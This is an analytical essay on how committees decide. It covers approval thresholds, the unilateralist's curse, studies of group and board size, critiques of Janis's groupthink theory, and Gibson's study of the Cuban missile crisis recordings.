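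The left side is how many times more likely a good project is than a bad one to get exactly k approvals. The right side is the signal detection threshold from the first section, inverted because the committee now needs evidence of safety. In the example, p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.3, and if a miss costs 100, the right side is (0.05 × 100) ÷ 0.95, or 5.3. Three approvals out of five give only 2.3 on the left, while four give 12.7, so the plan needs four approvals and two objections stop it. If a miss costs 1,000, the right side is 53, and only five approvals, which give 69, are enough.

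Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, though the required number should grow more slowly than the committee. When members are equally prone to both mistakes, the best rule also moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows. In the example with a miss costing 100, the best rule is four approvals out of five, six out of nine, or nine out of fifteen. A board that expands therefore needs to revisit its threshold. If it grows from five to nine members and still lets any two stop a plan, false alarms rise from 47 to 80 per cent. Better judgement also moves the best rule towards a simple majority. If each of the five members were right 90 per cent of the time about both safe and dangerous plans, a majority would be best when a miss costs 100.

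Sah and Stiglitz's model leaves out much of what a committee does. Members can share only a yes or a no, so they cannot combine two half-convincing clues into a convincing one, and the model assumes they all want the same thing. Sah and Stiglitz argue that members with reasonable judgement have no motive to vote against their own evidence, whatever the threshold. But they compare only a member who follows the evidence with one who does the opposite, and leave out the member who has doubts but approves anyway, expecting somebody else to object. A low threshold for halting may encourage that, and it makes a lone objector personally answerable for the halt. Either effect would mean the group catches fewer dangers than the table shows.

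### When any one actor can go ahead

In a hierarchy, as Sah and Stiglitz define it, a project moves up from level to level and goes ahead only if every level approves. This gives the same result as a unanimous committee, often with less work, because nobody has to study a project that a lower level has rejected. In the opposite arrangement, which they call a polyarchy, any unit can accept a project on its own. With the same members, a polyarchy accepts the most projects, good and bad, and a hierarchy accepts the fewest. A polyarchy therefore suits a world in which most proposals are good. If any of the five people in the example could launch a dangerous plan, somebody would do so 83 per cent of the time.

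Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine this situation among people who all want the common good. Each of N actors estimates the value of an initiative, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. An actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the initiative is really harmful and p is the chance that one actor wrongly thinks it beneficial, then:

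chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and each actor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors and 58 per cent with five, even though nobody in the model is reckless or selfish. The risk rises because the most optimistic opinion decides, and that opinion becomes more exaggerated as the group grows. The jury theorem concerns the middle of the group's opinions, which becomes more accurate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

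The curse also works in reverse, when any one member can block something that needs everybody's agreement. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has this power over its resolutions. The one-vote halting rule gives it to every member of a committee, which is why the rule stops 83 per cent of safe plans. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as equivalent with the sign changed, which is correct within their model. But a group facing extreme stakes may reasonably accept many mistaken vetoes (false alarms) to avoid one mistaken launch (a miss).

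They propose several remedies. The best, where possible, is for the actors to pool their information. An actor who cannot talk to the others can estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it harmful, just as a sensible bidder at an auction assumes that the winner has probably overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead only if the estimate is above 0.54 when two actors could act, and above 1 when four could. The actors can also agree to abide by a majority vote. In simulations with five actors, a majority vote came close to what someone who knew the true value would achieve. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines the following February at a conference at Asilomar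 in California.

One objection is that many unpopular acts by individuals turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the two urns, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote could include people outside the circle who would be affected. They also accept that the curse may have done some good in societies that were too deferential to authority. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the objection further. The historical argument is strongest when a failed initiative does limited damage, because a society can then keep the successes and drop the rest, and much weaker when one failure could be final.

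### Experiments on size

The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested groups on a task with uncertain evidence and a clear score. Students ran the central bank of a simulated economy for 20 quarters, setting the interest rate to keep unemployment near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent. At some point in the first ten quarters a lasting shock hit the economy, and the students had to spot it among random fluctuations. They did not know its size, its direction or the equations behind the economy. Each quarter they began with 100 points and lost 10 for every percentage point by which they missed either target. They also lost 10 points whenever they changed the interest rate, which discouraged them from reacting to every small fluctuation.

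In *Are two heads better than one?* (2005), Blinder and Morgan found that groups outscored individuals without waiting for more data before acting, whether they decided by majority or unanimously. Groups of five Princeton students averaged 88.3 points, against 85.3 for individuals. In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), they repeated the experiment with 252 Berkeley students in groups of four or eight. Each student played twelve games alone, twelve in a group and twelve alone again. Groups averaged 86.6 and individuals 81.1.

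Part of that gap probably reflects learning. The students averaged about 77 before they joined a group, so an overall average of 81 implies that they averaged about 85 when they played alone afterwards. By then, practice or lessons from their teammates had closed much of the gap.

Groups of eight scored 2.3 points higher than groups of four. The gap shrank to 1.3 points when Blinder and Morgan controlled for the members' average ability, and to 1.0, which chance could easily explain, when they also controlled for the best member's score. The larger groups did not respond to the shock any faster, and their first interest rate change was no more likely to be in the right direction. They made about 0.27 fewer changes per game, against an average of about 2.25, and so incurred fewer penalties. Blinder and Morgan suggest that the best size may lie between four and eight, or that these two sizes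 are too close together to show much difference. Naming the highest-scoring student as leader did not help the groups either, though leaders only broke ties, announced decisions and received a larger reward.

The students had no fixed odds to rely on, so the task involved some ambiguity. But they played the game repeatedly, could correct a bad interest rate in the next quarter, and stood to earn about $20. The experiments show that a committee need not be slow. They provide little evidence about whether eight people would be safer than four when a single mistake cannot be undone.

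### Company boards and cabinets

Studies of company boards involve real money and careers, but they face reverse causation, because companies choose how many directors to have, and a company in trouble might appoint more to get help. Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Those with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. The link held after he allowed for company size, industry and several other differences, but he found no consistent link among boards with fewer than six members.

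German law offers a way around this problem because, since 1976, it has raised the minimum size of a supervisory board from 12 directors to 16 when a company reaches 10,000 domestic employees. In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) compared companies on either side of that threshold, as the forecasting researchers did with their top teams. Just above it, return on assets (profit relative to total assets) was 2 to 3 percentage points lower and Tobin's Q was 0.20 lower. A comparison around the introduction of the law gave similar results. The weaker performance lasted, so the disruption of adding new people does not fully explain it.

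*Does Board Size Matter? Harvard Corporate Governance Blog Post Details Findings* (Mutual Fund Directors Forum, 2023) lists explanations that the researchers explored, including friction in reaching decisions, poor coordination and free-riding, where directors leave the work to one another. Free-riding is the most worrying of these for an oversight body, because the halting threshold offers no protection if each member assumes that another has read the safety report. The German result is the strongest evidence that extra seats can do harm, but it compares boards of at least 12 with boards of at least 16, so it does not show that five directors would do better than nine. It also measures profit and market value, and a board that rightly stopped a profitable but dangerous project might look worse on both.

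Evidence about governments is weaker. Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *To how many politicians should government be left?*, examined a half-joking claim by the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson that cabinets stop working well at about 20 members. They counted cabinet members in 197 countries and territories, where cabinets ranged from 5 to 54 members, and compared cabinet size with indicators of human development and good government. Countries with larger cabinets scored lower, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.88, and scores fell below the world average at around 20 members.

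Those correlations look stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers averaged all the countries with cabinets of the same size before calculating them, which hides how much those countries differ. Large cabinets are also more common in Africa and Asia, and small ones in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, so the pattern may reflect differences in wealth or history. Causation may also run the other way. A government under threat may give ministries to rival factions to keep them loyal, and Klimek and colleagues themselves suggest that cabinets grow in less democratic countries because cabinets matter less there.

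*Parkinson's Law Quantified* (Klimek, Hanel and Thurner, 2008) explains the figure of 20 by modelling a cabinet as a network in which each member talks to at most eight others and switches sides when more than 60 per cent of them disagree. Below ten members, everybody talks to everybody and the cabinet always reaches agreement, except that eight members can get stuck four against four. From 10 to about 18 members, each new seat adds about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of a lasting split. Beyond about 20, each adds only half as much, because separate factions can already form. The paper also shows that this turning point moves if each member talks to six others instead of eight, so the figure of 20 depends on an assumption about how many colleagues each member talks to. The model measures only whether members agree, not whether they choose the right policy.

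## Does groupthink explain disastrous decisions?

A low halting threshold protects a group only if the members who see a danger say so. The best-known explanation of why they might keep quiet comes from the American psychologist Irving Janis, who studied decisions that ended in disaster and concluded that the people who made them had been too eager to agree. He called this groupthink. The word was in an American dictionary by 1975, and people still use it to explain many kinds of failure. The management scholar Ramon Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, notes that Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to the British prime minister, used it 15 times in evidence to Parliament about the government's response to Covid-19. Janis's explanation implies that a cabinet or board should be wary of its own friendliness, but if he was wrong, a group that guards against friendliness may overlook the real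 cause of its mistakes.

### Janis's theory

Irving Janis defined groupthink as striving for agreement so strongly that a group stops appraising its options realistically. *Groupthink*, his early statement of the theory, begins with a question President Kennedy asked after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis did not think stupidity was the explanation, because Kennedy's advisers were among the ablest people in American government. He read hundreds of documents about that decision and three others, which concerned the Korean War, the escalation in Vietnam and the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

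Janis expanded the theory into a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set it out as a chain of causes, in which each stage leads to the next:

| Stage | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A cohesive group; insulation from outsiders; a leader who pushes a favoured option; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and beliefs; high stress with little hope of a better option than the leader's; low confidence after failures or in the face of a very hard or morally troubling choice |
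| Striving for agreement | Members want consensus more than they want a realistic appraisal |
| Eight symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; explaining away warnings; stereotypes of outsiders; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Seven defects | Few options considered; few objectives considered; no second look at the preferred option; no second look at rejected ones; poor search for information; biased use of it; no contingency plans |
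| Result | A low chance of success |

Cohesion is the members' attachment to one another and to the group. Janis thought a group needed at least moderate cohesion to fall into groupthink, but that cohesion alone was not enough. One difficulty for his theory was that people who feel accepted by a group usually speak more freely in it. Janis replied that members of a close-knit group adopt its wish for harmony as their own and come to believe sincerely in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, rather than holding back out of fear. He thought this helped them cope with stress, since shared confidence eases anxiety about a risk and belief in the group's goodness eases guilt.

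Janis found the symptoms in all four disasters. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the Americans had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be sailing round Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu. They were in fact on their way to attack him. Janis saw the laughter as a sign of the illusion of invulnerability. In 1964 some of President Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would make North Vietnam negotiate. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would do it. Johnson greeted Bill Moyers, an adviser with doubts about the war, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

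### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to start the overthrow of Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had discussed the plan with, among others, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state; Robert McNamara, the defence secretary; Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother; McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA; and Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff.

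According to Janis, the group relied on several false assumptions. They believed that the United States could keep its role secret, even after news of the plan began to leak. They expected a surprise raid by obsolete B-26 bombers to destroy Castro's air force. They thought that Castro's army was too weak to stop a small brigade from holding a beachhead, and that he could not put down uprisings in support of the brigade. Janis accepted that faulty intelligence was largely to blame for the last three assumptions, but he stressed that none of the advisers had questioned the CIA's planners about them.

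Several people had doubts. Schlesinger sent the president and Rusk a memorandum with strong objections, but then said little in the meetings. He later reproached himself for raising only "a few timid questions". Three officials outside the group, Chester Bowles, Edward Murrow and Roger Hilsman, objected strongly, but Rusk did not pass on their views. President Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to a meeting, where Fulbright spoke against the plan, and the president then moved to another item. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and Schlesinger should not push the matter any further.

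Janis thought the president had encouraged this silence without meaning to. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt at once and did not ask whether others shared it. At the most important meeting he asked members to vote individually but did not call on Schlesinger, whose objections he knew about. The consensus was partly an illusion, since Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara had different assumptions about the plan.

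Schlesinger's silence fits the theory less well than it seems to, because Janis described groupthink as a sincere loss of doubt, not deliberate silence, and Schlesinger never stopped doubting. The psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 with this distinction in mind. Esser's 1998 review of the research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reports that McCauley found public agreement without private acceptance in two of six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. In the other four, members seem to have persuaded themselves. A secret ballot can therefore bring out doubts only in groups whose members still have them.

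### A political explanation

Janis relied on the histories and memoirs available in the early 1970s. Over the next 25 years, officials declassified more documents, and participants gave long interviews and published more memoirs. In 1998 the Stanford psychologist Roderick Kramer used this material to re-examine the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions. He found that the wish to preserve the group's cohesion mattered less than Janis thought, and that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences. They especially wanted to avoid damage to their reputations and losses they considered politically unacceptable. On this reading, if the decisions were badly flawed, it was because of how each president saw his choice.

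Kramer's account fits Robert Kennedy's warning to Schlesinger. Advisers who believe the leader has already decided, for reasons of his own, have little to gain by arguing over the plan's details. But even a president who cared only about his reputation would have had a strong reason to check whether the invasion could work, because a public defeat was likely to hurt him more than a quiet cancellation. Political calculation therefore explains Kennedy's reluctance to cancel better than it explains why nobody tested the CIA's assumptions. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) report in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* that Kramer suggested other motives, such as the wish to keep political power, may produce groupthink in government.

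The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If members keep quiet to preserve harmony, the leader can invite criticism. If the leader's own political interests drive the choice, inviting criticism will achieve little, and the group needs someone independent of the leader with the power to delay the plan.

### Testing the theory on historical cases

In 1992 the political psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues ran the most ambitious historical test of groupthink. They examined ten decisions, seven that Janis had analysed and three that he had suggested as possible further examples of groupthink. For each decision, coders used a method called a Q-sort, ranking a fixed set of statements by how well each described the group as a particular historian portrayed it. The researchers then compared the rankings with an ideal pattern for groupthink and another for vigilant deliberation.

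Esser reports that the results agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases and also classified the Chamberlain government's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. The other two candidates were the rescue of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized in 1975, and the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Neither fit, as both groups looked more vigilant than groupthinking. The hostage rescue still failed, and eight American servicemen died.

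Tetlock and his colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in the chain. Faults in the group's structure and procedure, such as insulation or a leader who pushes one option, were strongly linked to striving for agreement. Striving for agreement was strongly linked to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. Cohesion and stressful circumstances were only weakly linked to striving for agreement, and Tetlock's team suggested a simpler theory that leaves both out.

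These estimates rest on ten cases, and Janis had used seven of them to develop the theory. The historians also knew how each decision had ended, which may have coloured their descriptions of the meetings. Hindsight is particularly likely to have inflated the link from symptoms to defects, because a historian who thinks a group was foolish may describe it as both smug and careless.

McCauley examined eight decisions, counting the missile crisis as two, for eight conditions that might lead to groupthink. All eight groups were cohesive and faced an outside threat, so neither condition could separate the good decisions from the bad. Aldag and Fuller report that the other six conditions were present in 21 of 36 instances (58 per cent) across the six groupthink decisions, and in 5 of 12 (42 per cent) across the two sound ones. Without Watergate, where all six were present, the groupthink figure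 drops to 50 per cent, and a gap of eight points between so few cases could easily be chance.

### Cohesion in the laboratory

Most experiments that varied cohesion directly found little effect. Matie Flowers (1977) compared groups of friends with groups of strangers and found no difference in how many solutions they proposed or how many facts they used. Carrie Leana (1985) compared strangers with students who had worked together for 15 weeks and found that the strangers held back more information. In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data suggested that cohesion may do harm in larger groups when it comes from members liking one another rather than from commitment to the task (Esser).

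The best experimental evidence for Janis comes from Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They put 180 students into groups of three and gave them a factory problem. An ageing worker named Joe could not keep up, work piled up at his station, and output had fallen. The obvious answer was to remove Joe, but a better one was to rotate the workers every hour. To create cohesion, the researchers gave some groups a name and badges and had members list what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create threat, they filmed some groups and told them that recordings of badly run discussions would appear in training courses. Two coders marked each solution from 1 to 7, with these average results:

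| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cohesion** | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| **High cohesion** | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Among threatened groups, the cohesive ones did much worse, as Janis would have expected. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, and among unthreatened groups the cohesive ones did better on average, although that difference could have been due to chance. The reported symptoms did not fit the theory either. Members of cohesive groups said they were more comfortable raising points that others might dislike, and members of threatened groups reported slightly less annoyance with dissenters. Turner and colleagues point out that these answers may be unreliable, because people caught up in groupthink may sincerely believe that their group welcomes criticism.

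In a later experiment, the researchers gave some of the groups under groupthink conditions a distraction they could blame for a poor result. These groups made better decisions than groups without an excuse. The researchers concluded that members of a cohesive group under threat try to protect the group's good image, and that they think more clearly when failure would not damage it. Few real groups facing extreme stakes have such an excuse.

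A later, broader test gave the theory little support. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predicted relationships on people playing roles in a decision exercise. Two were statistically significant in the direction Janis predicted, seven were significant in the opposite direction, and 14 showed no clear effect (Aldag).

Laboratory results count against the idea that cohesion generally makes groups think badly, but they are less informative about cabinets. Students who have worn a badge and talked for five minutes are not as loyal to each other as people who have won an election together. They also do not risk their careers by disagreeing with two classmates, as cabinet members may when they disagree with colleagues.

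### Cases chosen for their failure

Janis looked for groupthink mainly in decisions that had already become notorious. Aldag and Fuller object that this cannot show what causes failure. Suppose that 80 per cent of all cabinets show self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity, whether their decisions turn out well or badly. Someone who studies ten disasters will find these symptoms in about eight and may well blame them for the disasters, even though they would be just as common in ten successes.

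The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart made a similar criticism in 1991. A McGraw Hill textbook points out that he had chosen his own case, the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940, in much the same way. Janis did include two successes, and researchers have since added others. By 1998 Esser could list ten documented cases of groupthink and five of vigilance, including the jury that acquitted the car maker John DeLorean of drug trafficking. The list cannot show how common groupthink is in ordinary decisions, because researchers chose every case because it was interesting.

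Aldag and Fuller's other main objection is that the eight symptoms may not belong together. If groupthink is a single condition, a group that shows one symptom should tend to show the others. Montanari and Moorhead tested this in 1989 with a questionnaire and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. Their analysis reduced the eight symptoms to five factors and the seven defects to three, and they found the overall structure too unstable to support Janis's version.

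Esser replies that the questionnaires may be at fault. One of them, which companies use in management training, asked people to judge what their colleagues privately thought, which they could hardly know. People's answers to its items on the same symptom were also inconsistent, with reliability between 0.02 and 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Esser also thinks groupthink can be a syndrome even when some symptoms are missing. A group without an enemy, for example, has nobody to stereotype.

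Aldag and Fuller had anticipated this weaker reading and saw a danger in it. Confidence in a decision and some pressure to agree are normal in any group that makes decisions, so finding a few symptoms is not evidence of a special condition. Janis himself wrote in 1989 that an investigator should find practically all the symptoms, together with the conditions and the defects. Aldag adds that some people now use "groupthink" for whatever a group did before a bad result. Used that way, the term applies to every group failure and can't explain why any of them happened.

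### Three attempts to improve the theory

*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reviews the psychologist Robert Baron's 2005 argument that groupthink occurs in far more settings than Janis thought. According to Baron, members only have to identify with the group, share a sense of what it approves of, and lack confidence in their own judgement, even if there is no crisis and they are not close friends. This could explain why experimenters found so little difference between cohesive groups and others, since both may have had the symptoms. But if the symptoms are that common, they cannot on their own explain why a few decisions end in disaster while most do not. Something else must matter, such as how bad the favoured option was to begin with.

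Paul 't Hart distinguished two situations that Janis had treated as one. In collective avoidance, a group expects to fail and its members reassure one another to avoid facing the danger, as in the stressful crises that Janis described. In collective overoptimism, the group sees a chance of great success and ignores the risks. 't Hart's example was the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. He argued that loyalty to the leader held this group together more than friendship did, and that its members acted on what they thought Reagan wanted.

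He and his colleagues also tested accountability as a possible remedy. Students played prison administrators dealing with a riot, and the researchers told some groups they would have to answer for their decisions. These groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. The researchers expected accountability to help in cases of collective avoidance but not overoptimism (Esser). That seems plausible, because people sure of success have little fear of having to explain a failure.

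In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* (2016), Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne describe the opposite of groupthink, which they call polythink. Members hold many conflicting views and push different policies, so the group quarrels, decides incoherently or does not decide at all. Its signs include leaks, mixed messages and compromises that nobody thinks are best. President Obama had promised in his campaign to withdraw from Iraq in 16 months, and some commanders wanted 23. He chose 19, which Mintz and Wayne attribute to balancing the two sides rather than to military or diplomatic merit.

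Polythink can narrow a group's choices, as groupthink does. A quarrelling group may drop options early to keep the argument manageable, then refuse to reopen them because nobody wants to repeat the quarrel. To tell the two apart, Mintz and Wayne compare the options and criteria that each member considers. Identical lists suggest groupthink, while lists that barely overlap suggest polythink. They think good decisions usually come from groups between these extremes, whose members agree on goals but differ about how to reach them.

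Together, the two concepts could easily be used to blame any failure, after the event, on either too much agreement or too little. Mintz and Wayne try to prevent this by requiring most of the symptoms to be present and by classifying the decision process without regard to its outcome. Their examples are mostly prominent American decisions about the Middle East, so the selection problem remains.

The effect of polythink on safety depends on what happens when a group cannot decide. Paralysis stops a dangerous plan that needs the group's approval, but if the plan goes ahead unless the group votes to halt it, paralysis has the same effect as failing to notice the danger.

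### Leaders and procedures

The best-supported part of Janis's theory concerns leaders who announce what they want. In Flowers's experiment, groups whose leaders pushed their own view proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, whether the members were friends or strangers. *Testing the groupthink model*, a laboratory study, found that groups with such leaders showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Members' tendency to conform made no difference in that study.

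Aldag and Fuller accept that this is the most consistent finding in the research, but they consider it partly true by definition, since a leader who discourages other options will hear fewer of them. Leana's results go somewhat further. Her groups tended to accept a solution that their leader stated early, but the members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their own solutions. Such a leader could mistake compliance for independent agreement.

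Some evidence also supports methodical procedures. In three of the four experiments Esser reviewed, a group's procedure affected its disagreements or the quality of its decision, roughly as Janis expected. The DeLorean jury showed no symptoms of groupthink although it was cohesive and under pressure, and the researchers who studied it attributed this mainly to its orderly method.

Janis recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at the start, that separate groups work on the same question, and that a group hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before it commits. Aldag thinks such advice can help a group under great stress, although he rejects the theory behind it. The experiments provide more evidence that it affects discussion than that it affects results. According to Turner and Pratkanis, the studies that varied both cohesion and leadership found that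 directive leaders limited discussion but did not make performance worse. Those studies used short, artificial problems, in which a group that had heard only a few facts might still find a reasonable answer.

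## What do the Cuban missile crisis recordings show?

Janis's best-known example of a group that avoided groupthink is the one that advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy secretly taped many of its meetings, so the case is unusually well documented. Scholars who listened to the tapes have since disputed much of the traditional story, including who wanted what and who made the final decisions.

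### The committee and the microphones

On 16 October Kennedy saw spy-plane photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and he called his advisers together the same day. Six days later, *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (Kennedy, 1962) made the group official as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, with Kennedy as chairman and twelve other regular members. They included Robert Kennedy, McNamara, Rusk and Bundy, who had all been involved in the Bay of Pigs decision, as well as Vice President Lyndon Johnson, the Treasury secretary Douglas Dillon, the CIA director John McCone, General Maxwell Taylor of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's counsel Theodore Sorensen, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Other officials often joined them. A photograph caption on the website History in Pieces names 17 people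 at one meeting.

That summer Kennedy had asked a Secret Service agent to hide microphones in the Cabinet Room. According to Naftali and Zelikow (2016), in *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*, the agent put them behind drapes and installed a buzzer-like switch at the president's seat. Most of Kennedy's aides, including Sorensen, learned of the system only years later. Naftali and Zelikow think he wanted material for a memoir. They doubt he performed for the tape, because he often said things that would have damaged him if made public.

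Every response the group considered looked bad. An air strike might miss some missiles, which the Soviets could then fire, and the CIA was not sure it had found every site. A surprise attack would also remind people of Pearl Harbor. An invasion would go further, but Taylor warned the president about the "deep mud of Cuba". A naval blockade would stop new shipments without removing the missiles already there. Diplomacy might fail while work on the sites continued. Coleman recounts in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* that the group leaned towards a strike at first, and that many members changed their minds as they heard more. By 21 October Kennedy had chosen the blockade, and he announced it on television the next day.

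### Why ExComm became a model

In the traditional account, Kennedy had learned from the Bay of Pigs. He wanted advisers who would question experts and disagree with him, and he set aside rank and protocol. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, brought in outsiders and had separate teams work on rival plans.

The events of 19 October fit this account well. The night before, the group had tentatively settled on a blockade in a meeting with the president. When it reassembled without him, someone called this a consensus. Taylor at once replied that he had not agreed, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Bundy reopened the case for an air strike, as did Dean Acheson, who had been President Truman's secretary of state and no longer held office. The members then split into two teams, one to write up the blockade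 and the other the air strike, and the teams criticised each other's papers. McNamara said more than once that afternoon that the United States would at least have to give up its own missile bases in Italy and Turkey. Nobody had reopened the argument about the Bay of Pigs plan in this way.

The tapes also lend some support to keeping the leader out of the room. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, studied Bundy's transcript of the 27 October meetings and noticed that Vice President Johnson said nothing while Kennedy was present but took an active part when Kennedy left. They agreed with Janis that the group had avoided groupthink, though they mentioned a rival theory that the group had silenced members who wanted military action. Dillon, Taylor and the Pentagon official Paul Nitze said little that day, although in later interviews they remembered holding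 strong views.

Much of the traditional account comes from Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), which the tapes contradict on several points. Sheldon Stern, a Kennedy Library historian and the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes, discusses these in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. The memoir describes a group without rank or a chairman and Rusk as often absent, but Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. It also presents Robert Kennedy as an early supporter of the blockade, but on tape he pressed for an invasion on the first day and was still raising military options in the second week.

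### How the blockade became acceptable

The sociologist David Gibson studied the tapes to find out how the group came to accept a blockade that it had repeatedly judged inadequate. He used conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns, respond to one another and interrupt. He selected about five hours, covering three decisions, from more than 20 hours of recordings and transcribed them again in fine detail. Steyer and Laroche (2013), in *Book review*, explain the theory behind his book, *Talk at the Brink*.

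Much of ExComm's talk consisted of stories about the future, in which an American action led to a Soviet reaction and so on. No speaker could claim to know how a story would end, so members could only ask whether each step followed plausibly from the last. The next speaker usually had to continue the story from the point it had reached, for example by adding another consequence. A danger several steps away therefore came up only if someone carried the story that far.

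In the early meetings, members often described how a blockade could end in disaster. The blockade would fail to remove the missiles and would give Soviet technicians time to get some of them ready to fire. The United States would then have to bomb operational missiles, and a Soviet crew might launch one at an American city, perhaps without permission. McNamara had warned about this on the first day, when he insisted that any air strike come before the missiles were operational.

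From 18 October, the group began to tell the story without that ending. *Telling, but Perhaps not Believing* (Gibson, 2012) describes how Robert Kennedy and Bundy tried to raise the danger again, but others interrupted or talked over them, then carried on as if nobody had heard. Gibson calls this suppression, and *Avoiding catastrophe* (Gibson, 2011) lists five forms of it. Members left the danger out, described it vaguely, censored themselves, failed to respond when someone mentioned it, or cut the story off before reaching it. No one had to plan the suppression. It mattered because a risk that nobody mentions can come to seem less likely, and because a leader usually has to justify a decision by what people have said in the room.

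Steyer and Laroche contrast this with Janis's theory. ExComm was open to disagreement, and its members discussed each option many times. But they rarely referred to earlier discussions, so an objection that had defeated a plan on Tuesday could go unmentioned on Thursday. Gibson calls this pattern "grouptalk". He thinks its results were good, because every option could end terribly and the president could choose one only after hearing an account of it that ended well.

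This was a poor way to decide. A better process would have compared the worst outcomes of each option. The blockade might still have been chosen, because an air strike had a similar danger. On 19 October the CIA reported that two missile sites were already operational, so by then even an immediate strike might have hit missiles that were ready to fire. The danger Gibson describes was therefore a weaker reason to prefer the strike than it had been on the first day.

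### What the tapes cannot show

Steyer and Laroche admire Gibson's book but have two main reservations. They say he builds an elaborate theory of storytelling and then uses it mainly to identify suppression, and that he treats events as decisions even when nobody visibly decided anything. In his second case, the group had to choose which ships to stop at the blockade line. It gave reasons for waiting until some ships had passed, which Gibson calls "decision-making by indecision".

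A larger difficulty is that the recordings capture what people said, not what they thought. Gibson himself reports that Kennedy worried aloud about the blockade's dangers after announcing it, so the president had evidently not forgotten them. The same words on tape would fit two explanations. The conversation may have made the blockade acceptable to him, as Gibson argues, or he may already have preferred it, and his advisers may have dropped an objection that no longer seemed useful.

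The recordings are also least complete where they are most important to Gibson's argument. Plotkin (2011), an archivist at the Kennedy Library, notes that the recordings from the first week cover only 16 and 18 October. They omit the late meeting on the 18th at which the group tentatively chose the blockade. Kennedy returned alone to the Oval Office around midnight and dictated what he remembered of it. Later gaps depended on when he used the switch. On 25 October he arrived late to a meeting, and only about 19 minutes of it survive on tape.

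Even so, notes and memories are worse evidence than the recordings. Gibson (2022), in *Minutes of History*, compared the recordings with notes that officials took in the same meetings, and found that note-takers could hide disagreement because they had to leave things out. Memory can also exaggerate disagreement. Sorensen remembered the discussion on the night of 27 October as "rancorous", but Welch and Blight found no sign of lost tempers in the transcript of that day.

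### 27 October

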